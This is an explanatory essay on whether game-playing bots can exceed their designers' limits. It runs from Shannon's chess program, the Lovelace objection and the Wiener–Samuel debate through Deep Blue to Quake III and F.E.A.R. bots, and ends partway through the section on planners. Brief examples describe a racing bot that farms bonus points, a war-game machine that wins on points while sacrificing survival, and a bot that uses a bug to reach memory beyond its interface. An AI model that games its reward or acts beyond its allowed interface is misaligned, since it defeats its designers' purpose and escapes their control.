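# Can game-playing bots exceed their designed limits? Scripted agents, learning agents and the evidence

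## What a game-playing bot is made of

A game-playing bot is a program that plays a game by receiving information about it and sending actions back. Chess engines and the computer opponents in strategy games are examples. Some bots follow rules that their authors wrote out in full, while others change their play through experience. Whether either kind can go beyond what its designers built depends on which part of the program is meant, so this section describes the parts first.

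### One step of play

Research software usually divides a game into steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of the same name, in which every game offers the same two commands. The first, reset, sets up a starting position and returns an observation of it. The second, step, takes an action, advances the game, and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The game advances only when step is called, so play is a loop in which the bot receives an observation, picks an action and sends it to the game.

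The library also requires a game's developer to declare in advance what the observations and actions can look like. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls these two sets the interface and defines it as a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ with at least two members and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ with at least one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the actions available to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, the program chooses one of 64 squares to pick a piece up from and one of 73 ways to move it. That makes 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. The list has no entry for offering a draw or knocking over the board, so no amount of training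 would lead the network to do either.

The history is the sequence of actions $a$ and observations $o$ that have crossed the interface so far, written $h_t = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$. The latest observation alone may not be enough to choose an action. In chess, for example, two identical boards can allow different moves, because a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle. AlphaZero's input therefore includes the last eight positions, the castling rights, and counts of repeated positions and of moves without progress.

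A policy is the rule that turns a history into the next action, or into probabilities over actions:

$$\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all possible histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of all ways of spreading a total probability of 1 over the actions. For example, after a certain opening, a policy might give 0.7 to one move, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two deliberately bad policies. One numbers the legal moves and always plays the first, and the other plays a legal move at random. Shannon played a few games against the random policy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

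A policy describes what a bot does, but not how its program does it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), separate the agent function, which is the abstract mapping, from the agent program that implements it. In principle, the program could be a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. Shannon considered this for chess, but he estimated that there are roughly $10^{43}$ positions, which is too many to list, so a chess program has to calculate its moves.

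### Scoring positions and looking ahead

The classic way of working them out combines an evaluation function with a look-ahead search. An evaluation function takes a position and returns a number that estimates how good it is for one side. Shannon's illustration, from White's point of view and in a shortened notation, begins like this:

$$f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p - 0.5w + 0.1m + \dots$$

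Each letter stands for the difference between White's count and Black's. The first six letters cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, while $w$ covers weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) and $m$ covers legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, ten more legal moves and one more doubled pawn, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, a lead worth two and a half pawns. Shannon admitted that the 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough guesses.

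To choose a move, the program has to try moves in its working memory and score the resulting positions, because a score for the current position alone is not enough.

Suppose material is level and White can take either a knight with the queen or an undefended pawn with a rook. A black pawn defends the knight. Counting only pieces, at Shannon's piece values, the score is +3 after the queen's capture and +1 after the rook's, so a program that stopped there would take the knight. A program that also considers Black's reply scores each capture by the reply that is worst for White. After the queen's capture, Black can recapture, which makes the score 3 − 9 = −6, or do something else, which leaves it at +3. After the rook's capture, no reply wins anything back, so the score stays at +1. The two captures are therefore worth −6 and +1, and the program takes the pawn.

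In symbols, White plays the move $i$ that achieves

$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the position after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$. Shannon's own diagram has three moves with three replies to each. The worst replies score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A deeper search adds more layers of the same alternation and works back from the end.

A chess engine's evaluation of a position depends heavily on where the engine stops calculating. Shannon pointed out that counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is meaningless, because one side may be a queen ahead only until the other recaptures. Engines therefore keep searching until the position is quiet, a stage that *General terms*, the glossary of the chess engine Stockfish, lists as quiescence search.

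The other problem is the time a search takes. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the number of lines by about a thousand, and three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon thought very optimistic, searching them would take more than 16 minutes for a single move. The Stockfish developers report over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so the same billion would now take about two seconds. Real engines also skip most of the lines, which lets them search much deeper. Shannon estimated that there are $10^{120}$ lines to the end of the game, so searching all of them remains hopeless.

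### Parameters and neural networks

The 9, the 5 and the 0.1 in Shannon's formula are parameters, numbers that shape the policy and that someone can change without rewriting anything else. Changing parameters can have a large effect on play. Shannon remarked that high values for positional weaknesses would make his machine a positional player, and that a more intensive search of forced lines would make it a combination player.

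A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters too, but it has vastly more of them, and nobody sets them by hand. Silver and colleagues write AlphaZero's network as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the final result. Feed in the same position with the same $\theta$ and the same numbers come out. Change $\theta$ and the network becomes, in effect, a different player.

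Bots that use networks still search. AlphaZero uses $\mathbf{p}$ to choose promising lines of play to explore, and it averages the evaluations it finds, whereas Shannon's method takes the worst case. In 2017 it beat a version of Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so judging positions better can make up for examining far fewer of them. Stockfish has since adopted a network too, while keeping its own style of search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the first version with a network, which was used alongside an evaluation that experts had handcrafted from chess concepts. The Stockfish developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1.

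### Three things that people call memory

People often say that a bot "remembers", and the word covers three different things.

One part of a game-playing bot is its record of the current game. In chess, this includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and who may still castle. Shannon encoded the placement of the pieces in 256 bits and estimated that about 3,000 bits would hold all the positions, move lists and interim scores needed to search three moves deep. The bot erases all of this when a new game starts.

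Another part is stored data that the program looks up. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings, which the machine would play "by memory" until the opponent departed from them. The Stockfish of 2017 could also look up moves in a table of perfect play for every ending with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven. Its hash table, which the Stockfish glossary says is "also known as memory", holds the results of earlier searches so that the engine need not start again when the same position arises from a different order of moves. The engine fills the hash table as it plays, while an opening book normally changes only if a person edits it.

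The parameters are the remaining kind. They contain no record of any particular game that one could look up, yet they affect every decision.

These differ in function but can share the same hardware. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950), a popular article, compared a computer's numerical memory to a clerk's work sheet and its program memory to the routine the clerk follows, and added that some machines kept both in the same hardware. Shannon's chess machine would have had all three kinds of memory. Even so, anyone who beat it once could have won again by repeating the same moves, unless someone added an element of chance. Its chief weakness, Shannon wrote, was that it "will not learn by mistakes", because the results of its games would not have changed its parameters or the rest of its program. How much a bot stores therefore does not show whether it learns.

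### Reward, training and deployment

Shannon's machine needed no feedback on its play because Shannon supplied the judgement. A learning bot needs some signal of success, usually reward, a number that training is meant to increase. Abel and colleagues define a reward function as any rule that assigns a real number to an action and the observation that follows it. The designer must also decide how to add up rewards over time. One common choice is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

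Reward is easy to confuse with an evaluation function because both attach numbers to play. In chess, AlphaZero's reward follows the result under the rules, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing a queen. The network's $v$ estimates this final reward during play, and the estimate can be wrong about who is winning. The reward can't be wrong in that way because it is set by the actual result, but it can still be a poor statement of what the designer wanted.

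Small choices, such as how the learning procedure treats the end of a game, change how a bot behaves. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing game that ends after a set number of laps. If the procedure treats the finish as a true ending, the bot learns to drive at full speed right up to the line, because it loses nothing if the car would have crashed a moment later. If the procedure treats the finish as an arbitrary cut-off, as if the race would continue, the bot learns to drive more safely and gives up some speed.

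Training is the period in which a procedure called a learning rule uses experience to adjust the bot's parameters. Deployment is the use of the bot afterwards. For AlphaZero the two were separate. Its chess network started from random parameters and trained for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, at about 0.04 seconds per move. After training, the program played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, winning 28 and losing none. During training it picked moves partly at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them, so that it would try different moves. In the match it played the most visited move.

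Today's Stockfish has the same division. The Stockfish developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions before they released it, and its parameters don't change however many games it plays. A learned policy that no longer changes during play is called a frozen policy. Not every bot works this way, and Abel and colleagues study settings in which the best agents never stop learning. But the distinction matters for any claim that a bot "learned" something during a match, because in many well-known cases the learning ended before the match began.

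A language model, which is a neural network trained on text, can also serve as a player. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) had software add each new game state to a conversation, take one legal action from the model's reply, and repeat until the game ended. The definitions still apply, since *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) treats the messages a model receives as observations and the messages it sends as actions. The three kinds of memory apply too, since the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts a language model's memory into its parameters, the stretch of recent text it can work with (the context window), and external storage. The puzzle games of *Witness* (2026) include external storage in the form of a list where the model writes its guesses about the rules. The software keeps the list from level to level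 and clears it before the next game.

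## Five meanings of "beyond its designed limits"

People who argue over whether a bot can exceed its designed limits often have different limits in mind. A checkers program that beats its author has exceeded the author's skill, while a racing bot that ignores the race has departed from what its designer intended. This section distinguishes five such limits.

| Limit | A bot exceeds it if it... | Example |
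|---|---|---|
| The designer's skill | plays better than its designer can | A checkers program beats the person who wrote it. |
| The designer's expectations | does something its designer did not predict | A chess program gives up its queen to force a checkmate that its programmer had not seen. |
| The designer's purpose | does something its designer did not want | A racing bot circles a patch of bonus points and never finishes the race. |
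| The policy space | follows a policy that its program could never come to follow | A bot whose program always plays the first legal move on its list plays the third. |
| The interface | affects something outside its fixed set of observations and actions | A chess bot that can only name moves alters the file that stores the board. |

The designer's skill, expectations and purpose are facts about a person, so whether a program exceeds them can vary between people and over time. A program may beat one of its two programmers and lose to the other, and a queen sacrifice that surprised a programmer is no longer surprising once the programmer has studied it. The policy space and the interface are facts about the software, so they are the same for every observer.

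A bot can exceed one of these limits without exceeding the others. Shannon could not have predicted the moves of his random chess player, but he easily checkmated it. A team that sets out to build a bot stronger than any of its members has no reason to be surprised if it succeeds. A designer may also know that a bot stalls for time when it is losing, dislike this, and release the bot anyway.

### Why no program leaves its policy space

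The policy space of a program $P$ is the set of all policies that $P$ could ever come to follow:

$$\Pi(P) = \{\pi : \text{some possible experience leads } P \text{ to follow } \pi\}$$

Suppose that $P$ plays some number of games and ends up following a policy $\pi$. Those games are an experience that leads $P$ to follow $\pi$, so $\pi$ belongs to $\Pi(P)$. $P$ can therefore never follow a policy outside $\Pi(P)$, however many games it plays. This follows directly from the definition of $\Pi(P)$ and doesn't show how large the set is.

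For example, suppose a chess bot looks one move ahead and scores each resulting position as material plus $c$ times its lead in legal moves. Its learning rule can only set $c$ between 0 and 0.1. If one move wins a pawn and leaves both sides with equally many legal moves, it scores 1. If another wins nothing but gives the bot eight more legal moves than its opponent, it scores $8c$, which is at most 0.8, so the bot will take the pawn however many games it plays.

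If a programmer raises the ceiling on $c$ to 0.5, the bot can learn to score the second move higher, because $8c$ is greater than 1 once $c$ passes 0.125. But that change replaces $P$ with a different program that has a larger policy space. Neither version can learn to account for an exposed king, since the formula has no term for one.

So when someone reports that a bot went "beyond its programming" in this sense, either the program changed or the person misjudged the size of the policy space. This is easy to misjudge because even a small game allows more policies than anyone would review before running the program. A toy game with ten distinguishable situations and three actions in each allows $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different policies, not counting policies that involve chance. With twenty situations, there are about 3.5 billion.

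If "interface" means every route by which a program can affect the world, then acting outside it is also impossible by definition. But designers work from a declared list of actions, and a bot can exceed the interface they had in mind because a permitted action can have an effect they didn't intend. For example, if a bug lets an odd sequence of button presses overwrite part of a game's memory, a bot can use only permitted presses and still change memory that nobody meant it to reach.

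### The argument that nothing new comes out

People have long argued that machines can't exceed their designers in any sense that matters. The best-known source of this argument is Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

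The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a similar line in 1887, as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts. Peirce credited every machine with two "inherent impotencies", a phrase that *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) revives with approval. One was a lack of all originality and initiative. The other was that people contrive a machine to do a certain thing and "it can do nothing else". This second complaint concerns the policy space, and it is correct, though the "certain thing" may turn out to be as broad as learning to play checkers. The charge about originality needs more of an argument. Written out, it goes like this:

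1. Every move that a bot makes follows from its instructions.
2. Whatever follows from the instructions, the designer put in.
3. So the designer put in every move, and the bot originates nothing.

Premise 1 is nearly right. A bot's moves follow from its instructions and everything else that reaches the program, including the opponent's moves, any training games, any random numbers and the occasional hardware fault. The designer does not supply all of these. A defender of the argument can reply that the designer still fixed how the program responds to each possible input, so an opponent only selects among existing responses. That seems fair, so the argument depends entirely on premise 2.

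"Put in" has two readings. On the first, the designer put in a result if the designer's instructions determine it. Premise 2 is then true, but the conclusion only repeats premise 1, that a bot's moves are consequences of its instructions and inputs. This rules out moves with any other cause and behavior outside the policy space, but the bot could still play better than the designer, surprise the designer or do something the designer would hate.

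On the other reading, the designer put in a result only if the designer knew of it or intended it. The conclusion would then be striking, since it would mean that a program can produce only what its author already had in mind, but premise 2 is false. Shannon could describe a scoring formula and a search procedure in a few pages, and together they determine a move in each of some $10^{43}$ chess positions. Shannon knew hardly any of those moves. One might say that he intended them all because he intended the program to play "whichever move scores best", but that intention doesn't specify which move that is.

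The argument looks convincing because it shifts from the first reading, on which its premise is true, to the second, on which its conclusion is interesting. The same slip can happen wherever a few rules have many consequences. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, described the Logic Theory Program, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote in the 1950s. The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than theirs. Whitehead and Russell's own axioms had made that shorter proof possible from the start.

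A stricter standard would call an act original only if nothing earlier determined it. Bots would fail that standard, but people might too. According to Burck, Newell and Simon held that people and computers are equally determinate, with genes as a person's first program and experience supplying the rest. Anyone who uses the strict standard to rank machines below their designers must therefore show that the designers meet it.

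Lovelace claimed less than people have argued from her words. In another of her notes, she wrote that the engine's main object was to put numbers to formulas "already known to us, or whose laws of formation are known to us". A person can know the law that produces a series without knowing its terms. She required that people know the procedure, and a procedure for learning would meet that requirement.

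### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) named Lovelace's objection and answered two versions of it. One version holds that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught. The other holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and attributed this largely to his own hasty calculations of what to expect.

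Turing also suggested that people think machines can't surprise them because they assume that a mind that takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. People make the same assumption when they infer that behaviour "determined by the designer's instructions" must be "known to the designer".

This decisively answers the claim about surprise, but by Turing's own account an observer can be surprised simply because they got their arithmetic wrong. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises his reply as suggesting that we can order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers we cannot predict. By that standard, Shannon's random chess player would be very original. Exceeding the designer's expectations therefore means little unless someone also shows that the unexpected move was good.

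Turing's remarks on learning machines, later in the paper, are more useful here. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but could still predict some of its behaviour. Within ten years, there was a program on which this expectation could be tested.

### Wiener against Samuel

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted how it evaluated positions as it played. He reported in a 1959 paper that a computer could learn to play better than the program's author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and a redundant, incomplete list of factors that might matter. Samuel did not specify how much weight each factor deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a position.

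Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used checkers programs of this kind as evidence in a December 1959 lecture, and *Science* printed a version the following May. In that paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected outright the view, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

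Wiener reported that checkers programs exceeded their designers' skill, becoming markedly better than the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also thought they exceeded their designers' expectations, because their tactics could be "quite unforeseen" and even the weights behind their strategy showed originality. He admitted that the list of factors might be rigid. The programs were also clumsy at finishing off a won game, because most of them applied one strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board calls for a different one. That weakness is a good example of programs being stuck in their policy space, so Wiener was not claiming that they had escaped it.

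The rest of Wiener's case concerned purpose and relied on thought experiments instead of results. An army that wanted a machine to learn to fight a nuclear war could not train it on real ones, so it would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might similarly bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. The speed of machines would make this worse. Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but possibly only after the damage was done.

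Samuel published his refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He concluded that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

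Samuel and Wiener agreed that the program could outplay its author, as Samuel's own paper had reported, and that it did so by carrying out its instructions. Their disagreement over whether nothing comes out that has not gone in is mostly about words. Samuel has to mean that the instructions determine the output, which fits his talk of intentions derived by rule. If he had meant that the programmer knows the output in advance, his own paper would have contradicted him, because he had left the program to find weights that he did not know. Wiener was attacking this second claim, and he was happy to call a tactic original if nobody had foreseen it.

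They did disagree about facts on the question of control. Wiener thought that people might not understand a fast machine in time to stop it. Samuel thought machines posed no such threat, but his explanation of his own defeats gives Wiener some support. Samuel's explanation, as Burck reported it, was that the program used no technique unknown to people, but had the memory, accuracy and speed to complete in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. If people need years to check an analysis that a machine can act on in seconds, the machine will act before they have checked it. This is harmless in checkers, but elsewhere the danger depends on what the machine controls.

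The point about will does not answer the war game example either. A machine needs no will of its own to win on points while losing the country. It only has to carry out exactly the badly written purpose that someone gave it. Wiener had said something close to this in 1952, as Samuel (1981) noted in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, when he wrote that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel's claim that all the intentions come from the programmer is compatible with that and, if anything, explains how the harm would come about.

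Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his 1981 comments he judged that events had left Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". The later judgement is weaker than it sounds, at least for learning machines, because two decades without disasters from them tell us little if hardly any existed. Samuel (1983), in the talk *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, complained that learning was still not noticeable in AI systems in general.

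His position also rested partly on a forecast. He told Burck that people might conceivably build a machine as complex as the brain, and that such a machine could act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Giving odds suggests that he did not consider such independence impossible by definition.

### Deep Blue

Samuel's view of machines led him to a further conclusion, which he called a paradox. He wrote in 1962, and repeated in the 1983 talk, that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". Chess was later a good test of this claim. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion in a match.

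In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, in a six-game match with two wins, one loss and three draws. Its main designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, were much weaker players than Kasparov. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who helped them with its chess knowledge, was far stronger than they were but still rated well below Kasparov. We can safely infer from these gaps that Deep Blue could beat everyone who built it.

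Deep Blue did not learn during play, though its team adjusted it between games. It searched ahead with a much refined version of Shannon's method and scored positions with a large evaluation function, whose weights the team had set mostly by hand. A bot can therefore exceed its designers' skill without learning.

Deep Blue's strength came from applying its designers' rules far more often than they could. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, or up to 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second, without sleep, would need more than 1,100 years to do the same analysis for a single move. Samuel had told Burck in 1964 that a champion chess program, if anyone built one, would owe its success to memory, accuracy and speed, as his checkers program did, and he was largely right about Deep Blue.

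This also shows that the paradox relies on an ambiguity in "smarter than the machine." If the phrase means understanding how to build the machine, then anyone who builds a working machine is smarter than it, including Hsu and his colleagues, who built Deep Blue. But they were not better than Deep Blue at chess. They could still build it because a person can write down a procedure that finds good moves without being able to find those moves themselves.

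Of the five limits, Deep Blue clearly exceeded its designers' skill. It must also have exceeded their expectations on many individual moves, since nobody can run a search of that size in their head. It did not exceed their purpose, because IBM wanted it to win. Its play stayed inside the policy space of its program, as all play does. It also stayed within its interface. It could not move the pieces itself, so one of its designers sat across from Kasparov and moved them for it.

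### The Lovelace Test

Because surprise is so easy to produce, some researchers have looked for a stricter sign that a machine has originated something. In *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) argued that Turing's test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation, had encouraged trickery by programmers who knew they were only fooling people. They proposed a replacement based on the relation between a machine, its output and its designer.

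Take an artificial agent $A$, its designer $H$ and an output $o$. The agent passes if three conditions hold:

- $A$ produces $o$.
- $o$ results from processes that $A$ can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
- $H$, or someone with $H$'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how $A$ produced $o$ by appeal to $A$'s architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

This meaning is stricter than exceeding the designer's expectations. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* points out that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, and that a program passes this test only if its programmer cannot explain the result afterwards. A queen sacrifice that surprises the programmer does not pass if the programmer can print out the search and find the line that led to checkmate. Deep Blue would fail because its designers, though they could not have foreseen its moves, could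 explain them given time and the machine's records.

The obvious objection is that the test measures what the designers know. Suppose two teams own identical copies of a bot, and one team has lost its documentation and its best engineer. The copies work the same way and play the same moves, but one might pass the test and the other fail. A bot that passed could also fail later, without any change to its code, if someone on the team worked out what the code was doing. The test would favour badly organised programs over clear ones, which can't be right if it is meant to detect something valuable in the machine.

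It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. AlphaZero's designers can list every multiplication and addition in the network and every step of the search that leads to a move. If that suffices, no working program will ever pass, because such a list always exists. If an explanation has to be in terms that a chess player could follow, many moves by neural networks might pass today and fail in a few years, as researchers learn to interpret the networks. Wiener conceded that people can probably understand any machine sooner or later, which also makes the verdict depend on how long the designers are allowed to take.

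The test was meant to examine the relation between a designer and a program's output, so it deliberately takes the designer's knowledge into account. It works as intended against trickery, because a programmer who has planted a trick can always explain it, but it is much less useful for finding out what a bot can do.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, criticised the test for lacking clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. In his alternative, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints for a creative work and then checks whether the machine's work meets them. The evaluator does not have to judge whether the work is surprising, and the outcome no longer depends on whether the designer can explain it.

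## How scripted bots decide, and why they can still surprise

Deep Blue was a scripted agent because its developers fixed its policy and playing did not alter it. Most computer opponents in commercial games are also scripted agents, yet players quite often report that one has learned something or outgrown its script. Knowing how scripted bots choose their actions makes such reports easier to judge. Most of these bots use state machines, numerical preferences, behaviour trees, planners or a mixture of these.

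### State machines

A finite state machine is always in exactly one of a limited number of states and switches to another when a specified condition holds. *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001) illustrates this with a light switch, which is either on or off, and then outlines a bot with four states: gathering items, attacking, chasing an enemy and retreating.

Jean-Paul van Waveren wrote the computer opponents for *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 shooting game by id Software in which players collect weapons in an arena and score points by killing each other. He got the job after an in-house attempt failed. Sanglard's *Quake 3 Source Code Review* quotes a passage from the book *Masters of Doom* according to which the earlier bots "behaved, basically, like bots".

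Van Waveren's own bot has eleven states, which he calls nodes. In Seek Long Term Goal, the bot heads for something worth having, such as a rocket launcher. In Battle Chase, it usually goes to the place where it last saw an enemy. Each node contains a list of if-then rules, and the program runs through the current node's rules ten times a second. If the node no longer fits the situation, the program switches to another, repeating this until it reaches one that fits.

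The rules for Battle Fight are typical. If the bot has died, it switches to Respawn. If it has no enemy left, it switches to Seek Long Term Goal. If the enemy has gone out of sight, the bot either gives chase or returns to its long-term goals. Otherwise it chooses a weapon, moves, aims and fires if it can, and then checks whether it should retreat. One rule involves chance. If the enemy is invisible and not shooting, the bot has a 20% chance of losing track of it at each check. At ten checks a second, the chance that this rule has not ended the fight after one second is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A scripted bot can therefore act differently when it meets the same situation again.

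Van Waveren prints a log of about 45 seconds of play by a bot named Grunt. Grunt sets off for the rocket launcher and picks up bullets and a shotgun on the way. An enemy appears, and Grunt retreats, still heading for the rocket launcher. When the enemy goes out of sight, Grunt gives chase. Within five seconds the enemy appears and disappears three times, and Grunt switches between Battle Fight and Battle Chase at every change. Later Grunt retreats again, and while in Battle Retreat, on its way to collect ammunition, it kills its opponent with the plasma gun. It reaches the rocket launcher about six seconds later. Every change in Grunt's behavior comes from a rule that van Waveren wrote, although the sequence could pass for the story of a cautious fighter who loses patience.

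### Numerical preferences

The Battle Fight rules require the bot to choose a weapon, but separate formulas determine which one. Each weapon has a formula that turns the current situation into a number, and the bot uses the weapon with the highest number. Van Waveren calls these formulas fuzzy relations, after fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

The lightning gun fires a bolt with a range of 768 units. If the bot doesn't have the gun, its score is 0, and the same goes if the enemy is more than 800 units away. If the enemy is within 768 units, the score depends on ammunition: 70 with 50 rounds, 77 with 100, and 80 with 200 or more. Between these points the program interpolates. For an enemy 500 units away and a bot with 75 rounds, the score is

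$$70 + \frac{75 - 50}{100 - 50} \times (77 - 70) = 73.5$$

If the bot's plasma gun scores 72 at that moment, the bot will use the lightning gun, which scores higher. With only 50 rounds, the lightning gun would score 70 and the bot would use the plasma gun.

The program also interpolates over distance. At 784 units, halfway between 768 and 800, the gun scores 36.75, half of 73.5, although its bolt can't reach that far. If every other weapon scored lower, the bot would select a gun that couldn't hit the enemy. Van Waveren writes that the bot uses the gun only when the enemy is within range, so he either overlooked this case or thought it too rare to mention.

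He considered neural networks but decided against them. Training them would have required more complex methods, storing them would often have taken more memory, and he thought it was hard to see what rules a trained network follows. A formula like the one for the lightning gun is text that anyone can read and correct.

### Fixed characters and tuned numbers

*Quake III Arena* has 32 bot characters. In a manual on making new ones, van Waveren, writing as Mr Elusive (2000), says each character has four files, which cover its general characteristics, weapon preferences, item preferences and chat lines.

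The characteristics are mostly numbers between 0 and 1. A character with an attack skill below 0.2 doesn't move while attacking. From 0.2 to 0.4 it moves only forwards and backwards, and from 0.4 it circles its opponent. Raising the skill from 0.39 to 0.40 therefore changes its movement very visibly, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.39 may not change its movement at all. Only a person can make such a change. Van Waveren writes that the characters "do not change during gameplay", and that a character has the same style and skill every time someone picks it.

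Setting hundreds of these numbers by hand is slow, so his thesis describes a way to tune them automatically. It is a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection:

1. Some number of bots, for instance ten, start with the same preferences and fight duels.
2. The program ranks them, for example by wins and losses.
3. It picks two parents, favouring high ranks, and one bot to replace, favouring low ranks.
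4. It averages the parents' numbers, changes the results slightly at random, and gives them to the bot it is replacing.
5. The duels start again.

If one parent scores the lightning gun at 70 in some situation and the other at 80, the new bot starts from 75, and the random change might make it 76. The developers can run the game much faster than normal, which makes many rounds practical. The procedure changes only the numbers in the formulas and adds no new factors. For example, the lightning gun formula doesn't include the enemy's health, so breeding can't make the choice depend on it.

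This doesn't happen in an ordinary match, though some people would call it learning. In Debian's *ai_main.c*, a copy of the released bot code from a community-maintained version of the game, the setting that names a character to breed is empty by default.

### Behaviour trees

State machines become hard to manage as they grow. Four states allow 4 × 3 = 12 switches between them and eleven allow 110, and the author has to decide which switches to include and when each should happen. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog, warned that in a state machine for a character's entire behaviour, any change would risk unexpected results.

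Behaviour trees, which became popular after *Halo 2* (2004), avoid most of these connections by arranging behaviours in order of priority. At each decision the program starts at the top of the tree and works its way down. A branching point called a selector tries its branches in order until one succeeds. Another kind, called a sequence, runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. The branches end in tests, such as whether an enemy is visible, and in actions, such as shooting. A small tree for a guard might be a selector with these branches:

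- Sequence: an enemy is visible; the gun has ammunition; shoot.
- Sequence: there was a noise; walk towards it.
- Patrol.

Suppose the guard sees an intruder but has no ammunition. The shooting sequence fails at its ammunition test, so the selector tries the next branch. If the intruder has made a noise, the guard walks towards an armed opponent while carrying an empty gun. The author probably didn't foresee this, but it follows from the tree. The author can easily fix it by adding a branch for fetching ammunition above the one for noises, without changing the rest of the tree.

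### Planners

With a planner, developers supply goals and actions, and the program works out which actions to take and in what order. Jeff Orkin of Monolith Productions built one for *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game released in 2005. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) describes the aim as characters that decide how to do something as well as what to do.

*Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains that the state machine in *F.E.A.R.* has only three states. One moves the character to a place, and the other two play animations. A soldier takes cover by moving to a place and then playing a ducking animation. The planner handles the difficult part, which is choosing where to go and which animation to play.

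Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can take it, and effects, which it brings about. This format comes from STRIPS, a problem-solving program that researchers at Stanford developed in 1970. A simplified set of actions for a soldier might look like this:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | The gun is loaded. | The enemy is dead. |
| Reload | The soldier has ammunition. | The gun is loaded. |
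| Punch | The enemy is within reach. | The enemy is dead. |
| Run to enemy | The way is clear. | The enemy is within reach. |

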